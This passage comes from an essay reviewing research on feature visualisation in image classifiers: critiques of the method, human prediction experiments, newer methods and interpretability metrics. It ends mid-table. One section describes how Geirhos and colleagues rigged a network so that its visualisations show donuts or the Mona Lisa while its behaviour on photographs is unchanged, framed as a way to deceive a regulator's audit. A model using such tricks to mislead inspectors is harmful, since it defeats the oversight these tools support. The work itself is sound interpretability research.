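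The strictest option is to let g be a second network that has learned to generate realistic images. This gives the most photographic results, but makes it hard to tell whether any part of the picture came from the unit or from the generator. For example, the dog-head unit might respond only to the snout, and the generator might have added the ears.

### Choices that the result does not show

A viewer who sees only the finished picture of a dog can't tell what the program was maximising. The target may have been one neuron at one position, a channel across the whole image, an entire layer or one of the network's output categories. For a category, it also matters whether the program maximises the raw score or the probability. Often the easiest way to raise the probability of "beagle" is to lower the scores of the other categories, which needn't make the image look more like a beagle.

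The finished picture also doesn't reveal the penalty or the form of g, and the four-pixel unit shows that these can determine what it depicts.

One image usually shows only one kind of thing that a unit responds to. To get several kinds, researchers compute a batch of images together and add a term that rewards them for differing. This is how they found that the unit that looked like a dog-head unit actually responds to fur texture. But *Feature Visualization* mentions that the reward can also make unrelated things appear, such as eyes. Someone who notices eyes in one of six images therefore can't be sure whether they matter to the unit or appeared because the other five images had none.

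Finally, researchers select which pictures to publish. The article describes its examples of random directions in a layer as "hand-picked for interpretability". In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) report that, for their opening figure, they stopped the program after 6, 32 or 512 steps, depending on which image looked best, and remark that nobody has a principled way to choose. Selection is less of a concern when researchers publish everything, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did with an appendix covering every channel of the network, but they had still settled on the procedure because they liked the pictures it produced.

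### Tuned until people could read them

That last fact is the starting point of an essay by Crook for Explainable Intelligent Systems, a German research project on explainable AI. Crook observes that "iterative tweaking" happens twice. The program tweaks pixels to raise an activation, and the researchers tweak the program to get images they find intelligible, keeping the changes that help. Crook compares this with a psychologist who tries one statistical analysis after another. In this comparison, the network is the data, the visualisation procedure is the analysis, the image is the result, and the researcher's sense that the image is intelligible is the threshold for a publishable finding. Psychologists accept such work as exploration, but to confirm a hypothesis they want the analysis fixed in advance. So intelligible feature visualisations can't confirm that a network's units are intelligible,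 because researchers would have discarded a method that made the units look unintelligible.

The argument is convincing about that one hypothesis, but the images could still be useful for finding out what a particular unit does. Crook doesn't claim otherwise. He calls exploration a necessary first step and suggests that the images show the most intelligible part of what a unit contributes. Researchers could also answer the objection by fixing a procedure in advance and applying it to new networks, including one with random weights. If the untrained network also produced charming animals, that would show that the charm came from the procedure.

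Offert (2017) argues in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* that two layers of interpretation come before anyone looks at the picture. Networks work with lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which nobody can imagine as a space, so someone has to reduce them to two or three dimensions. Someone also has to add a penalty or other constraint so that the result resembles natural images. He calls what the network holds internally "non-concepts", which people can describe only in terms of things they already have concepts for.

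Offert is right about where the constraint lies, but the reduction of dimensions fits scatter plots better than feature visualisations. A synthetic image has as many dimensions as any other input to the network. A unit responds in some way to every possible image, though, and the visualisation shows the viewer only one of them. The claim about non-concepts may also be too pessimistic, since the high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1 had no ready name until researchers coined one.

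Offert's best example concerns a classifier that Yahoo built to detect pornography. Gabriel Goh synthesised images for it, ranging from the most to the least pornographic, and the least pornographic showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery. According to Goh, the training set probably included landscapes as examples of harmless pictures. The synthetic images revealed a link to scenery that the output's official name, "safe for work", would have hidden. Offert advises showing many images rather than one.

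In later work with Peter Bell, Offert calls feature visualisations "technical metapictures". "Metapicture" is the art theorist W. J. T. Mitchell's term for a picture about pictures. Offert and Bell think people should treat a feature visualisation as an illustration of how a network sees, not as a trace of it like a photograph. In their view, the easier such an image is to read, the less it represents the network, because each constraint that makes it readable replaces part of the network's way of seeing with part of ours.

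This is right if the network's way of seeing means whatever activates its units most, but it is wrong about how the four-pixel unit behaves on photographs. The penalised white patch shows that behaviour more accurately than the stripes do, and is easier to read. A constraint can therefore make a picture more like the inputs a unit normally receives, while moving it further from the maximum.

Offert and Bell also used synthetic images to guess what ImageNet's photographs contained. The image for the "fence" category seemed to show people behind the fence, and when they went through the category's 1,300 photographs, they found some scenes like that. In the image for "sunglasses", they saw desert landscapes reflected in the lenses. The photographs did contain reflected landscapes, but Offert and Bell had read the desert into the synthetic image themselves. They had to look at the photographs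 to check both guesses.

### A unit for feathers that looks like a donut

Geirhos and colleagues asked whether a feature visualisation could be entirely wrong about a unit. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. To show that this is possible, they added a small circuit to InceptionV1.

The circuit uses two existing units, F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to donuts. A new detector, E, looks at the input and outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. This is an easy distinction, because synthetic images start as noise and never come to look like photographs. Three more units follow, with k a very large number:

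$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

When the input is a photograph, E is 1. The large number pushes B down to zero and cancels out in C, so A equals F and responds to feathers. When the input is synthetic, E is 0, so C drops to zero and A equals D, which responds to donuts. The program that visualises A uses synthetic images at every step, so it produces a picture of a donut, even though A does not respond to donuts in photographs.

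Geirhos and colleagues trained the detector on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 synthetic images, and it correctly classified 99.49 per cent of new ones. They then altered the network so that visualising any unit in the last layer produced another unit's picture. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. By replacing D with a filter containing a picture of their choice, they also made visualisations show the *Mona Lisa*, a Vermeer portrait and a litter of terrier puppies.

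A second method works without a detector. Synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that stay inactive up to the highest activation photographs produce and dominate above it. In a ResNet-50, another image classifier, this made the pictures for all 512 units in a layer almost identical without changing the network's accuracy.

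Both methods require someone who can alter the network and wants to mislead. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a company hiding something from a regulator's audit, and admit that this may rarely happen. They also concede that an inspector who knew about a particular trick could easily detect it, and that D and F keep their accurate pictures even though A doesn't. For an ordinary network, the demonstration shows only that the input that activates a unit most might do so through a pathway that photographs never use.

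### Photographs and synthetic images inside an unaltered network

To test whether something like this happens without sabotage, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unaltered InceptionV1 processes photographs and synthetic images. They used units in the last layer because each stands for one ImageNet category, so the correct answer is known. For each layer, they measured whether the same units were relatively active for two images. They scaled the results so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same category, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different categories. Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so they sampled ten categories, with ten synthetic images for each.

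Through the first two thirds of the network, the similarity between synthetic images and photographs of the same category was close to 0. In those layers, a synthetic cat is about as similar to a photographed cat as a photographed pizza is. Similarity rose only in the last third. A reviewer asked whether any unfamiliar image would score as low, so the researchers tested two other collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet categories. Photographs of the same kind in these collections still resembled one another much more than synthetic images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers.

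Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images. This goes somewhat beyond the measurement, which covers one network, one visualisation method and only output categories, not hidden units such as the dog-head unit. The measurement also counts every unit in a layer, including those with no influence on the final answer, so a synthetic cat and a real one could differ in most units and still be classified as "cat" through the same few important ones. Still, using the synthetic dog as a guide to how the network handles real dogs assumes a similarity that the measurement didn't find.

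Passing the test wouldn't prove a picture trustworthy either. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass might pass, and viewers would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### What a maximum can guarantee

The third part of *Don't trust your eyes* is a proof about what anyone could learn from such images in principle. It treats a unit as a function f that assigns each image an activation between 0 and 1, and is generous to the viewer, who receives a perfect visualisation:

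$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max})$$

These are an image that activates the unit least, an image that activates it most, and the two activations. The viewer may then use any rule D whatever to predict the unit's response to new images. The theorem says that for every f and every D there is another function f′ with exactly the same visualisation for which

$$\max_x \big|\, f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \,\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

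A viewer who ignores the pictures and always guesses the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the difference between them. So using the pictures is not guaranteed to improve on that guess.

The proof can be illustrated with a slider that gradually turns an image of an empty lawn into one of a dog's head. One unit stays inactive until the halfway point, then rises to its maximum. Another starts rising immediately, reaches its maximum at the halfway point and stays there. Both units are least active for the lawn and most active for the dog's head, so both can have the same pair of pictures. But on the halfway image the first is inactive and the second is fully active, so any prediction made from the pictures alone must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

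Knowing more about the unit hardly helps. The theorem still holds if the viewer knows that f is a neural network, that training made it minimise its average error, that it consists of straight pieces, or that it only ever rises or only ever falls. A companion theorem shows that in all these cases the viewer can't even be sure whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing a limit on how quickly the activation can change helps with this second question, if the limit is low enough. Perfect prediction is guaranteed only if the unit always gives the same output, or if its input is a single number and its graph is a straight line.

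The theorem concerns guarantees and doesn't establish how often images of real units mislead viewers. The experiments in the next section show that people predict activations from these images better than chance, and Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction. Viewers' habits of interpretation may suit the units that training tends to produce, but nobody knows how to tell in advance when they do. Goodman's "grue" example raised much the same problem about inferring the colour of unseen emeralds from those already observed. The theorem gives no reason to prefer photographs either, since two units can respond most strongly to the same ten photographs but respond differently to others that look very similar.

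Geirhos and colleagues still call feature visualisations a useful tool for analysing what networks represent internally. They recommend using them for exploring, not for confirming, and always together with other methods, including photographs from the dataset. Crook's comparison with psychology had led to the same distinction between exploring and confirming.

### Matching photographs instead of maximising

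Newer methods tie the synthetic image more closely to real ones. MACO, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, again builds the image from waves, but fixes each wave's strength at the value found in a typical photograph. The program can adjust only the waves' positions, so it cannot increase the total amount of fine detail.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real photographs instead of maximising activations. It uses about 50 reference images. For an output category, these are random photographs from that category, and for a hidden unit, they are the image patches that activate it most. The program adjusts the synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the reference images. In each channel, it sorts each image's activations from lowest to highest, averages the sorted lists from the reference images,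 and reduces the squared differences between that average and the synthetic image's list. A synthetic image crowded with dog heads would have too many high values in the dog-related channels, so the method discourages the repetition that makes older images hard to read. Sorting also discards where in the image each activation occurred, which may be why the method still has trouble with arrangement, for instance with ambulances and the face of a Persian cat.

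For hidden units, the program also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it affects the target. Without this weighting, grass that happens to be behind many birds could show up in the picture of a beak detector.

VITAL's images are much easier to recognise. Görgün and colleagues gave synthetic images of ImageNet categories to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. For images made from a ResNet-50, CLIP chose the right category 67 per cent of the time with VITAL, 13 per cent with MACO and 7 per cent with the method of *Feature Visualization*. It chose correctly for 69 per cent of real photographs.

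The VITAL paper also reports a study with 58 people. In one part, participants rated how well an image fitted a given word, and in another, how well the image for a hidden unit fitted photographs that activate it. VITAL got far more high ratings than the other methods in both. In the hardest part, participants described an unlabelled image in a word or short phrase, and a language model scored how close the description came to the category's name. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than those of MACO and DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses statistics of real images. In a separate multiple-choice study of hidden units with 42 people, participants answered correctly 95 per cent of the time with VITAL and 89 per cent with MACO, but the study covered only nine units.

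These studies show that people can recognise what VITAL's images depict, but they are weaker evidence that the images depict what the unit responds to. The program builds the image of a hidden unit to resemble the patches that activate it most, so it isn't surprising that people find the image similar to such patches. Similarly, the reference photographs in the naming task came from the category whose name was the right answer.

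Two checks by Görgün and colleagues show how much the result depends on choices outside the network. When they added 20 images from other categories to the reference set, CLIP's success rate dropped from 67 to 47 per cent. The standard image for a category is not weighted by importance, and for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, it shows the whole mushroom. When they applied the weighting, most of the mushroom disappeared, leaving the cap. They describe this as a trade-off between what people find easy to interpret and what the network uses.

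Inside the network, VITAL's images resemble photographs more than the older images do. In the second-to-last layer, its synthetic images of five dog breeds fall in the middle of the clusters formed by photographs of those breeds, while the older images gather in one spot far from all of them. This is encouraging, but Geirhos and colleagues had already found the difference to be smallest in late layers, and Görgün and colleagues don't report the comparison through all the layers.

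### What a legend can supply

A legend could list every choice the researchers made. For the dog-head unit it might read: "Synthetic image, computed from random noise to activate one channel as strongly as possible. 2,560 steps, with random shifts, rotations and changes of size. First attempt, not selected." For a VITAL image it would also have to say which photographs served as references and whether the program weighted the activations. A newcomer wouldn't follow all of it, but would at least learn what kind of picture it is. A specialist could repeat the procedure with other settings and see whether the dog head still appears.

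People don't learn how a unit behaves on photographs by making a picture that activates it, so they can't put that information in a legend. They could accurately write under the picture of the altered unit A that the image strongly activates A, but to discover that A responds to feathers, they would have to show it photographs of feathers and donuts. They would also have to test the dog-head unit on photographs to learn whether it fires for a dog seen from behind, how strongly it fires for a fox, and whether it also fires for something nobody has thought of.

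The label for that picture would be "donuts". It describes the image correctly, but it is wrong about how the unit responds to photographs and leaves out how the image was made. If the person who wrote it saw only the picture, it also adds no evidence beyond the picture. It can still help a researcher choose which photographs to test first, and here a single photograph of a donut would be enough to show that something was wrong.

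## Experiments in which people use the pictures without labels

Researchers can test what people learn from pictures of a unit by showing them the pictures without a label and asking which new photographs will activate the unit. People who can answer correctly must have learned something about the unit from the pictures.

### One trial

A participant sees nine images on the right of a screen that strongly activate one unit of a network, nine on the left that activate it least, and two photographs in the middle. One photograph also activates the unit strongly and the other hardly at all, and the participant has to pick the strong one. For the dog-head unit, the right side might show terriers and beagles, the left side plates of food and shop fronts, and the middle a spaniel on a beach and a bus. The participant clicks a 1, 2 or 3 beside the spaniel to show how confident they are. No label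 for the feature appears on the screen, and the participant doesn't have to supply one.

Psychologists call this a forced-choice task because participants cannot answer "I don't know". Someone who guesses every time will be right in about half the trials, so the baseline is 50 per cent.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were the first to measure in this way how well people can predict the activations of units in a network's intermediate layers. They made the task as easy as they could by taking the two photographs in the middle from opposite extremes of a set of 50,000, so the scores estimate how well people do in the best case.

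### Photographs beat synthetic images

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks answered questions about 45 units of InceptionV1. They did this with synthetic images made by the method of *Feature Visualization*, with photographs, and with no reference images. They chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with the synthetic images, 92 per cent with the photographs, and close to 50 per cent with no reference images. The last result suggests that the two photographs they were choosing between didn't give the answer away by themselves. When they were right, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs than with synthetic images.

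People therefore learned something from the synthetic images, but made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with ordinary photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline. One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage, since the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images, so the questions should be about those. That seems reasonable if the goal is to predict a network's behaviour, but it is a weaker answer to the original argument for synthetic images, which was that they isolate what a unit responds to from whatever happens to appear beside it in photographs.

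The synthetic images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues stopped the program early, once the activation matched that of a photograph, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. This difference in activation is therefore hard to remove.

The first experiment is also relevant to the worry that researchers publish only their best pictures. Nine of the 45 units were chosen because they looked especially interpretable, and the rest were chosen at random. People did only slightly better on the nine. This comparison only concerns the choice of units, so it doesn't answer Crook's objection that researchers tuned the whole procedure until they liked its pictures.

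A second experiment compared several layouts of images for 80 units. It had 23 participants, ten of whom knew about convolutional networks. When shown only one strongly activating image, participants scored 73 per cent with a photograph and about 65 per cent with a synthetic image. With nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating images, they scored 91 per cent with photographs and 72 per cent with synthetic images. Showing more images and including weakly activating ones both improved scores, but the improvements were larger with photographs. In the full layout, the score for photographs was almost the same as in the first experiment, but the score for synthetic images was ten points lower. The usefulness of synthetic images may depend a good deal on which units and people are in the study.

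Borowski and colleagues expected the experts to do better than the others, but found no significant difference. With so few people, they could have missed a modest advantage. Still, the result suggests that a newcomer needs very little background to use these grids. The thirteen lay participants heard a simplified explanation that didn't mention units, activations or networks. They were told that the images on the right were the "favorite images" of a "computer program" and that the task was to find another favourite.

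### What the participants thought of the pictures

Participants also rated how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of photographs that activate the same unit, on a slider from −100 to +100. The average was close to neutral, but individual ratings varied widely. The ratings covered three units that Borowski and colleagues had chosen for being interpretable, but doing the whole experiment changed the ratings significantly for only one of them. In conversation afterwards, a few participants said the synthetic images were exhausting to understand, and four said their first gut feeling was more reliable than further thought.

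Participants looked for colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects. The easiest units seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes. The difficult ones had reference images that varied widely or shared nothing that people have a concept for. For one unit, only four of the ten participants answered correctly with the synthetic images, but nine did with the photographs. For another unit it was the other way round. Ten answers per unit are too few to prove much, but photographs may not be the better choice for every unit.

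Borowski and colleagues also admit that participants' correct answers often surprised them, and that they didn't know how people had reached those answers. Some participants explained that they had looked at the weakly activating images on the left, noticed that one of the photographs in the middle belonged with them, and picked the other. Nobody measured how much this strategy could contribute until several years later.

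### Covering part of a photograph

A person who can pick out the spaniel may still not know what about the spaniel activates the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with a harder question in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Advocates of synthetic images had argued that these images show what causes a unit to activate, whereas photographs make the cause hard to isolate because features such as a dog's eyes and the rest of its face nearly always appear together. If this is right, people who study the synthetic images should be able to predict how hiding part of a photograph will change the unit's activation.

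In each trial, participants saw a photograph that strongly activates a unit and two copies of it, each with a square covering a different part. For the dog-head unit, one copy might hide the terrier's head and the other a sofa cushion. Participants had to choose the copy that still activates the unit more strongly, in this case the one with the cushion hidden. The square was 40 per cent as wide as the photograph, and a program had tried every position to find the ones that left the activation highest and lowest.

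Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions. Without reference images, they chose correctly 60 per cent of the time. With synthetic images, they scored 67 or 68 per cent (the paper gives both figures). They scored 66 or 67 per cent with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important region. The two lead researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the recruits, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

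People reached 60 per cent without any information about the unit, probably by assuming that networks respond to conspicuous things, so the pictures should be judged against 60 per cent rather than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Zimmermann and colleagues tested simple rules based on such assumptions. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives 63 per cent, and so does always choosing the copy in which the square hides the plainer region. Three of the researchers had judged separately which copy hid more of the main object. When their majority vote decided each trial, the first rule reached 70 per cent, more than participants achieved with any of the pictures. Pooling three people's judgments gives the rule some advantage over a single participant, but the rule uses no information about the unit.

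The participants also agreed with each other less than one might expect. Zimmermann and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is the proportion of trials on which two people give the same answer and p_e is the proportion expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The average values in the study went no higher than 0.40. If both people choose each side half the time, so that p_e is 0.5, a kappa of 0.40 means that they give the same answer in 70 per cent of trials. People who had studied synthetic images were relatively inconsistent with one another, even though they had all seen the same kind of picture of the same units. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people use photographs more consistently because they are more familiar with them.

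The gain of seven or eight points is small, but the test is demanding, since a large square can easily cover a snout, both eyes and an ear at once, and the two squares could overlap. People did better when the two copies differed more in activation. For some units, such as one that apparently responds to yellow and black, they did well with every kind of reference image, while for many others they stayed close to chance. The result clearly counts against the claim that synthetic images are especially good at revealing causes. It also shows that people can be much better at recognising another example of something than at identifying which part of the example matters.

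### Nine models and harder questions

The early experiments used only InceptionV1, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the original forced-choice task to nine networks, including InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). The largest had about thirteen times as many weights as the smallest, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

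With photographs as references, people scored around 80 per cent for every network, and most of the differences between networks weren't statistically significant. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Photographs were more useful than synthetic images for every network in which the researchers compared the two. (They left synthetic images out for vision transformers, a newer design, because they didn't trust the available methods for making them.)

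Zimmermann and colleagues found that a score of 80 per cent depends heavily on how extreme the test photographs are. They repeated the experiment for two networks, with the same kind of reference images at the sides of the screen but less extreme photographs in the middle. In the mildest change, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 photographs do. People's scores still fell sharply. With synthetic reference images, they fell close to chance when the questions became harder. The units that people had found easiest in the original task didn't necessarily stay easy.

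This matters for anyone who uses a grid of nine dog portraits as a guide to the dog-head unit. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so around 12,800 of them activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile does. People who have seen nine images from the top evidently have trouble with images still well above the middle of the range, where most photographs are.

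The comparison would be unfair if the photographs that activate a unit most strongly formed a separate group, with the unit responding to one thing at the top of its range and to something else lower down. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for such a group and found that the activations tapered off smoothly. That makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars could also produce a smooth curve.

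### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data partly so that others could develop automatic substitutes for human judges.

One substitute appeared the same year. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a program that does the forced-choice task by comparing images. It takes the nine photographs x₁ to x₉ that activate a unit most, and gives each photograph q in the middle the score

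$$s(q) = \max_{k=1,\dots,9} \mathrm{sim}(q, x_k),$$

where sim is a measure of how similar two images are. The program picks the photograph with the higher score. If the spaniel's similarity to the nearest of the nine dogs is 0.7 and the bus's is 0.3, it picks the spaniel. The proportion of correct choices is then the unit's interpretability score, and the paper reports that the program faithfully approximates human judgments.

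According to Colin and colleagues, Zimmermann, David Klindt and Brendel replaced human judges in 2024 with a measure of perceptual similarity between pairs of images. The automatic scores correlated with human ones and allowed many more units to be tested. These tests showed that differences between models came mostly from a minority of units that were very hard to interpret. The researchers linked these units to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so some units serve several features. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) goes beyond the forced-choice task. It proposes computed measures of how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they have several themes, along with user studies to compare the measures with human perception.

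These programs make interpretability easier to measure, but their success also makes it less clear what the task measures. The program that compares images has no rule about what the unit responds to. It doesn't need one that separates "dog heads", "fur" and "animals outdoors", because the spaniel resembles the beagle under all three descriptions. A person could also do well just by comparing images. The correlation doesn't prove that people do this, since the same questions can be easy for two different methods. But a high score alone doesn't show that somebody knows a general rule about the unit.

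### Knowing what a unit is not about

In 2026 Colin and colleagues tested the strategy that some of Borowski's participants had described. In their example, the weakly activating images on one side show corn. One of the two photographs in the middle also shows corn, so the other must be the answer. A participant can work this out without knowing what the strongly activating images have in common.

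To measure the effect, they ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each activated the unit, then replaced the nine strongest in the task with photographs from around rank 25,000, the middle of the list, and kept the weakly activating images. The replacements carry little or no information about what the unit responds to. If the task measured only whether people understand what activates the unit, participants should now have scored 50 per cent.

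For ResNet-50, 62 people gave 2,480 answers and scored 60.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0). For the vision transformer ViT-B/32, 46 people gave 1,840 answers and scored 53.6 per cent (51.3 to 55.9). Both scores are above chance, and the intervals don't overlap, so people can gain more by elimination with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32.

Differences in baseline matter when researchers compare networks. Colin and colleagues report that people in the 2023 study scored 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look slightly more interpretable. After subtracting each network's own baseline, ViT-B/32 looks more interpretable.

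| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the original task | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the room left above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues give the difference for ViT-B/32 as 27 points and conclude that the ranking reverses. However, subtraction isn't the only way to correct for a baseline. Suppose people recognise the feature in a proportion k of trials, and in the rest fall back on elimination, which gives the right answer with probability b. Their overall score p is then

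$$p = k + (1-k)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{p-b}{1-b}.$$

This gives the last row of the table, where the two networks are practically tied. Neither correction is obviously right, because nobody knows how people combine the two strategies when both are available. ResNet-50's lead disappears under either correction. The claim that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable is much weaker, because it holds only if the correction is done by subtraction.

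The baselines are also uncertain. Participants who saw nine unrelated photographs instead of the informative ones may have become confused and guessed, even in trials where they could have used elimination. In that case, elimination contributes more than one would estimate from the control. But people who can see what the strongly activating images have in common may not use elimination at all.

Elimination can still draw on real knowledge of a unit. If corn reliably leaves the unit inactive, or pushes its activation below zero, someone who has noticed this can use it to make correct predictions. This works in the task because the wrong answer comes from the same extreme as the images on the left, but it is less useful for finer distinctions. Knowing that the dog-head unit doesn't respond to plates of food is little help in deciding between a terrier and a fox. Elimination should also become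 harder when the photographs in the middle are less extreme, which may partly explain the sharp drop that Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2023, although nobody has tested this directly.

The control doesn't fully explain the earlier results, because people scored at least 23 points higher with informative images than with uninformative ones. In the second experiment of Borowski and colleagues, participants scored 73 per cent on trials that showed a single strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating images, which left them nothing to compare the wrong answer with. People also gained a few points from the pictures in the covering task, which had no weakly activating images either. These results suggest that people do learn what activates a unit from unlabelled pictures, but that a raw score of 80 or 90 per cent is too high a measure of how much they learn. Colin and colleagues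 dropped the forced choice in their main study and measured localizability and semanticity instead.

### The words that participants did get

None of these experiments put a label such as "dog heads" beside the pictures, but all of them used words to explain the task.

| Experiment | Explanation of the task | Practice | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 2020 | In person, until the participant understood; lay people heard about a program's "favorite images" | Practice trials with other units | After every trial |
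| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | Sixteen illustrated instructions about images that a machine "favored" | Blocks of four trials, repeated until all four were correct | During practice only |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | Which image in the middle matches the references on the right better | At least five trials | After every trial |

The instructions for the 2021 experiment used an invented example. The reference images showed something like birds, and the photograph contained a bird, a dog and some water, with a square over the bird in one copy and over the dog in the other. This made clear what the squares were for and how the reference images related to the choice. The question in the example trial for the 2026 control is which of the two photographs has "the target feature", so participants knew they were looking for a feature.

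These instructions served only as a legend, telling participants which images belonged together and what to do with them, but not what any particular unit responds to. A legend can be short, as in the 2023 wording, which Zimmermann and colleagues chose so that participants needn't know what the task was really about. Someone who had never heard of neural networks could follow it and score 90 per cent without learning that the images had anything to do with one.

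People can also learn to read the pictures from feedback, as they would from a legend. After each answer in the 2020 experiment, a green frame marked the correct photograph. Participants couldn't learn much about a particular unit this way, because the next trial usually concerned a different one, but they could learn how to read the grids in general. The lay participants in particular said that the feedback had helped them learn new strategies.

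The online experiments also excluded people who didn't pick up the conventions. In 2021, answers counted only if the participant completed a practice block without a mistake within five attempts. In 2023, about 57,000 of the 133,000 answers failed the quality checks. Roughly 10,600 of these failed only because the person had taken part before, and many others presumably came from people who were distracted or clicking at random. But the checks would also have removed anyone who tried hard and never worked out what the grids meant. The published scores therefore come from people who had already shown that they could read this kind of picture.

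Participants may also have silently labelled the pictures themselves, which would fit Barthes's hypothesis about photographs. Many of the strategies they described after the 2020 experiment, such as looking for colours or small objects, are easy to put into words. Psychologists sometimes make silent naming harder by having people repeat a meaningless syllable aloud while they work. If scores in the forced-choice task stayed the same under those conditions, that would be much better evidence that people can use the pictures without words. To test whether people can also manage without a legend, researchers could show them the grids with no instructions and only a green or red frame after each answer.

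## Experiments on what words add to a picture

Colin and colleagues had people study pictures of network features and then asked some of them to describe the features in words. Psychologists have more often supplied the words, giving them to half the participants and comparing the two groups. Those experiments used cartoons, coloured circles and imaginary aliens rather than parts of a neural network.

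### Clicking and describing

For their main study, Colin and colleagues trained SAEs on six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned through supervised training to sort photographs into categories that people had chosen. The other four are foundation models, which are meant as starting points for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with accompanying text.

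To compare similar features across models, the researchers picked one photograph for each of 559 broad classes of object. For each model, they took the three features that contributed most to its classification of each photograph. Some features were chosen for more than one photograph, so the number of distinct features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. All the features came from the end of the network, so the results may not hold for earlier layers.

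Participants studied each feature's synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps. They then either clicked on a new photograph (for localizability) or wrote a one-sentence description (for semanticity) and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. About 440 native English speakers took part online, and the analysis covers some 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed the quality checks. Participants had written guidance on the images but no labels for the features. They read on the welcome screen that they would get three hints about a "target visual element", that it might not be the main object, that the computer-generated hint could look bizarre, and that the AI would "never tell you in words" what the element was.

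The score for a click depends on a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the proportion of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click, and let p_μ be the same proportion for the heatmap's mean value. The localizability score is then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

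Suppose the new photograph shows a terrier on a sofa, and the mean is at the 70th percentile. A click on the terrier's ear, at the 91st percentile, scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30 = 0.85. A click on the sofa, at the 35th percentile, scores 0.25.

In an earlier version of the paper, Colin and colleagues stated that someone who clicks at random scores 0.5 on average. That is true only if the mean happens to sit at the 50th percentile. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile, so it falls below the mean with probability p_μ and then scores 0.25 on average, and otherwise it scores 0.75 on average. Its expected score is therefore

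$$0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1 - p_\mu) = 0.75 - \frac{p_\mu}{2},$$

which is 0.40 for the terrier. The later version drops the claim and says only that a click at the mean scores 0.5. When a feature fires in one small spot, the mean usually lies at a high percentile, so random clicks score even lower. The scale is therefore not quite as comparable across features as Colin and colleagues intended, and it is somewhat harsher on features that fire in small spots.

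The researchers measured the plausibility of the written descriptions and the agreement between them. For plausibility, a program cut a small square from each of the nine photographs at the point where the heatmap peaked, and CLIP converted the squares and the description into lists of numbers. The score is the average similarity between the description and the squares. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, compared with an average of 0.19 for descriptions paired with pictures of a different feature. For agreement, a language model compared the descriptions that different people wrote for the same feature.

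| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
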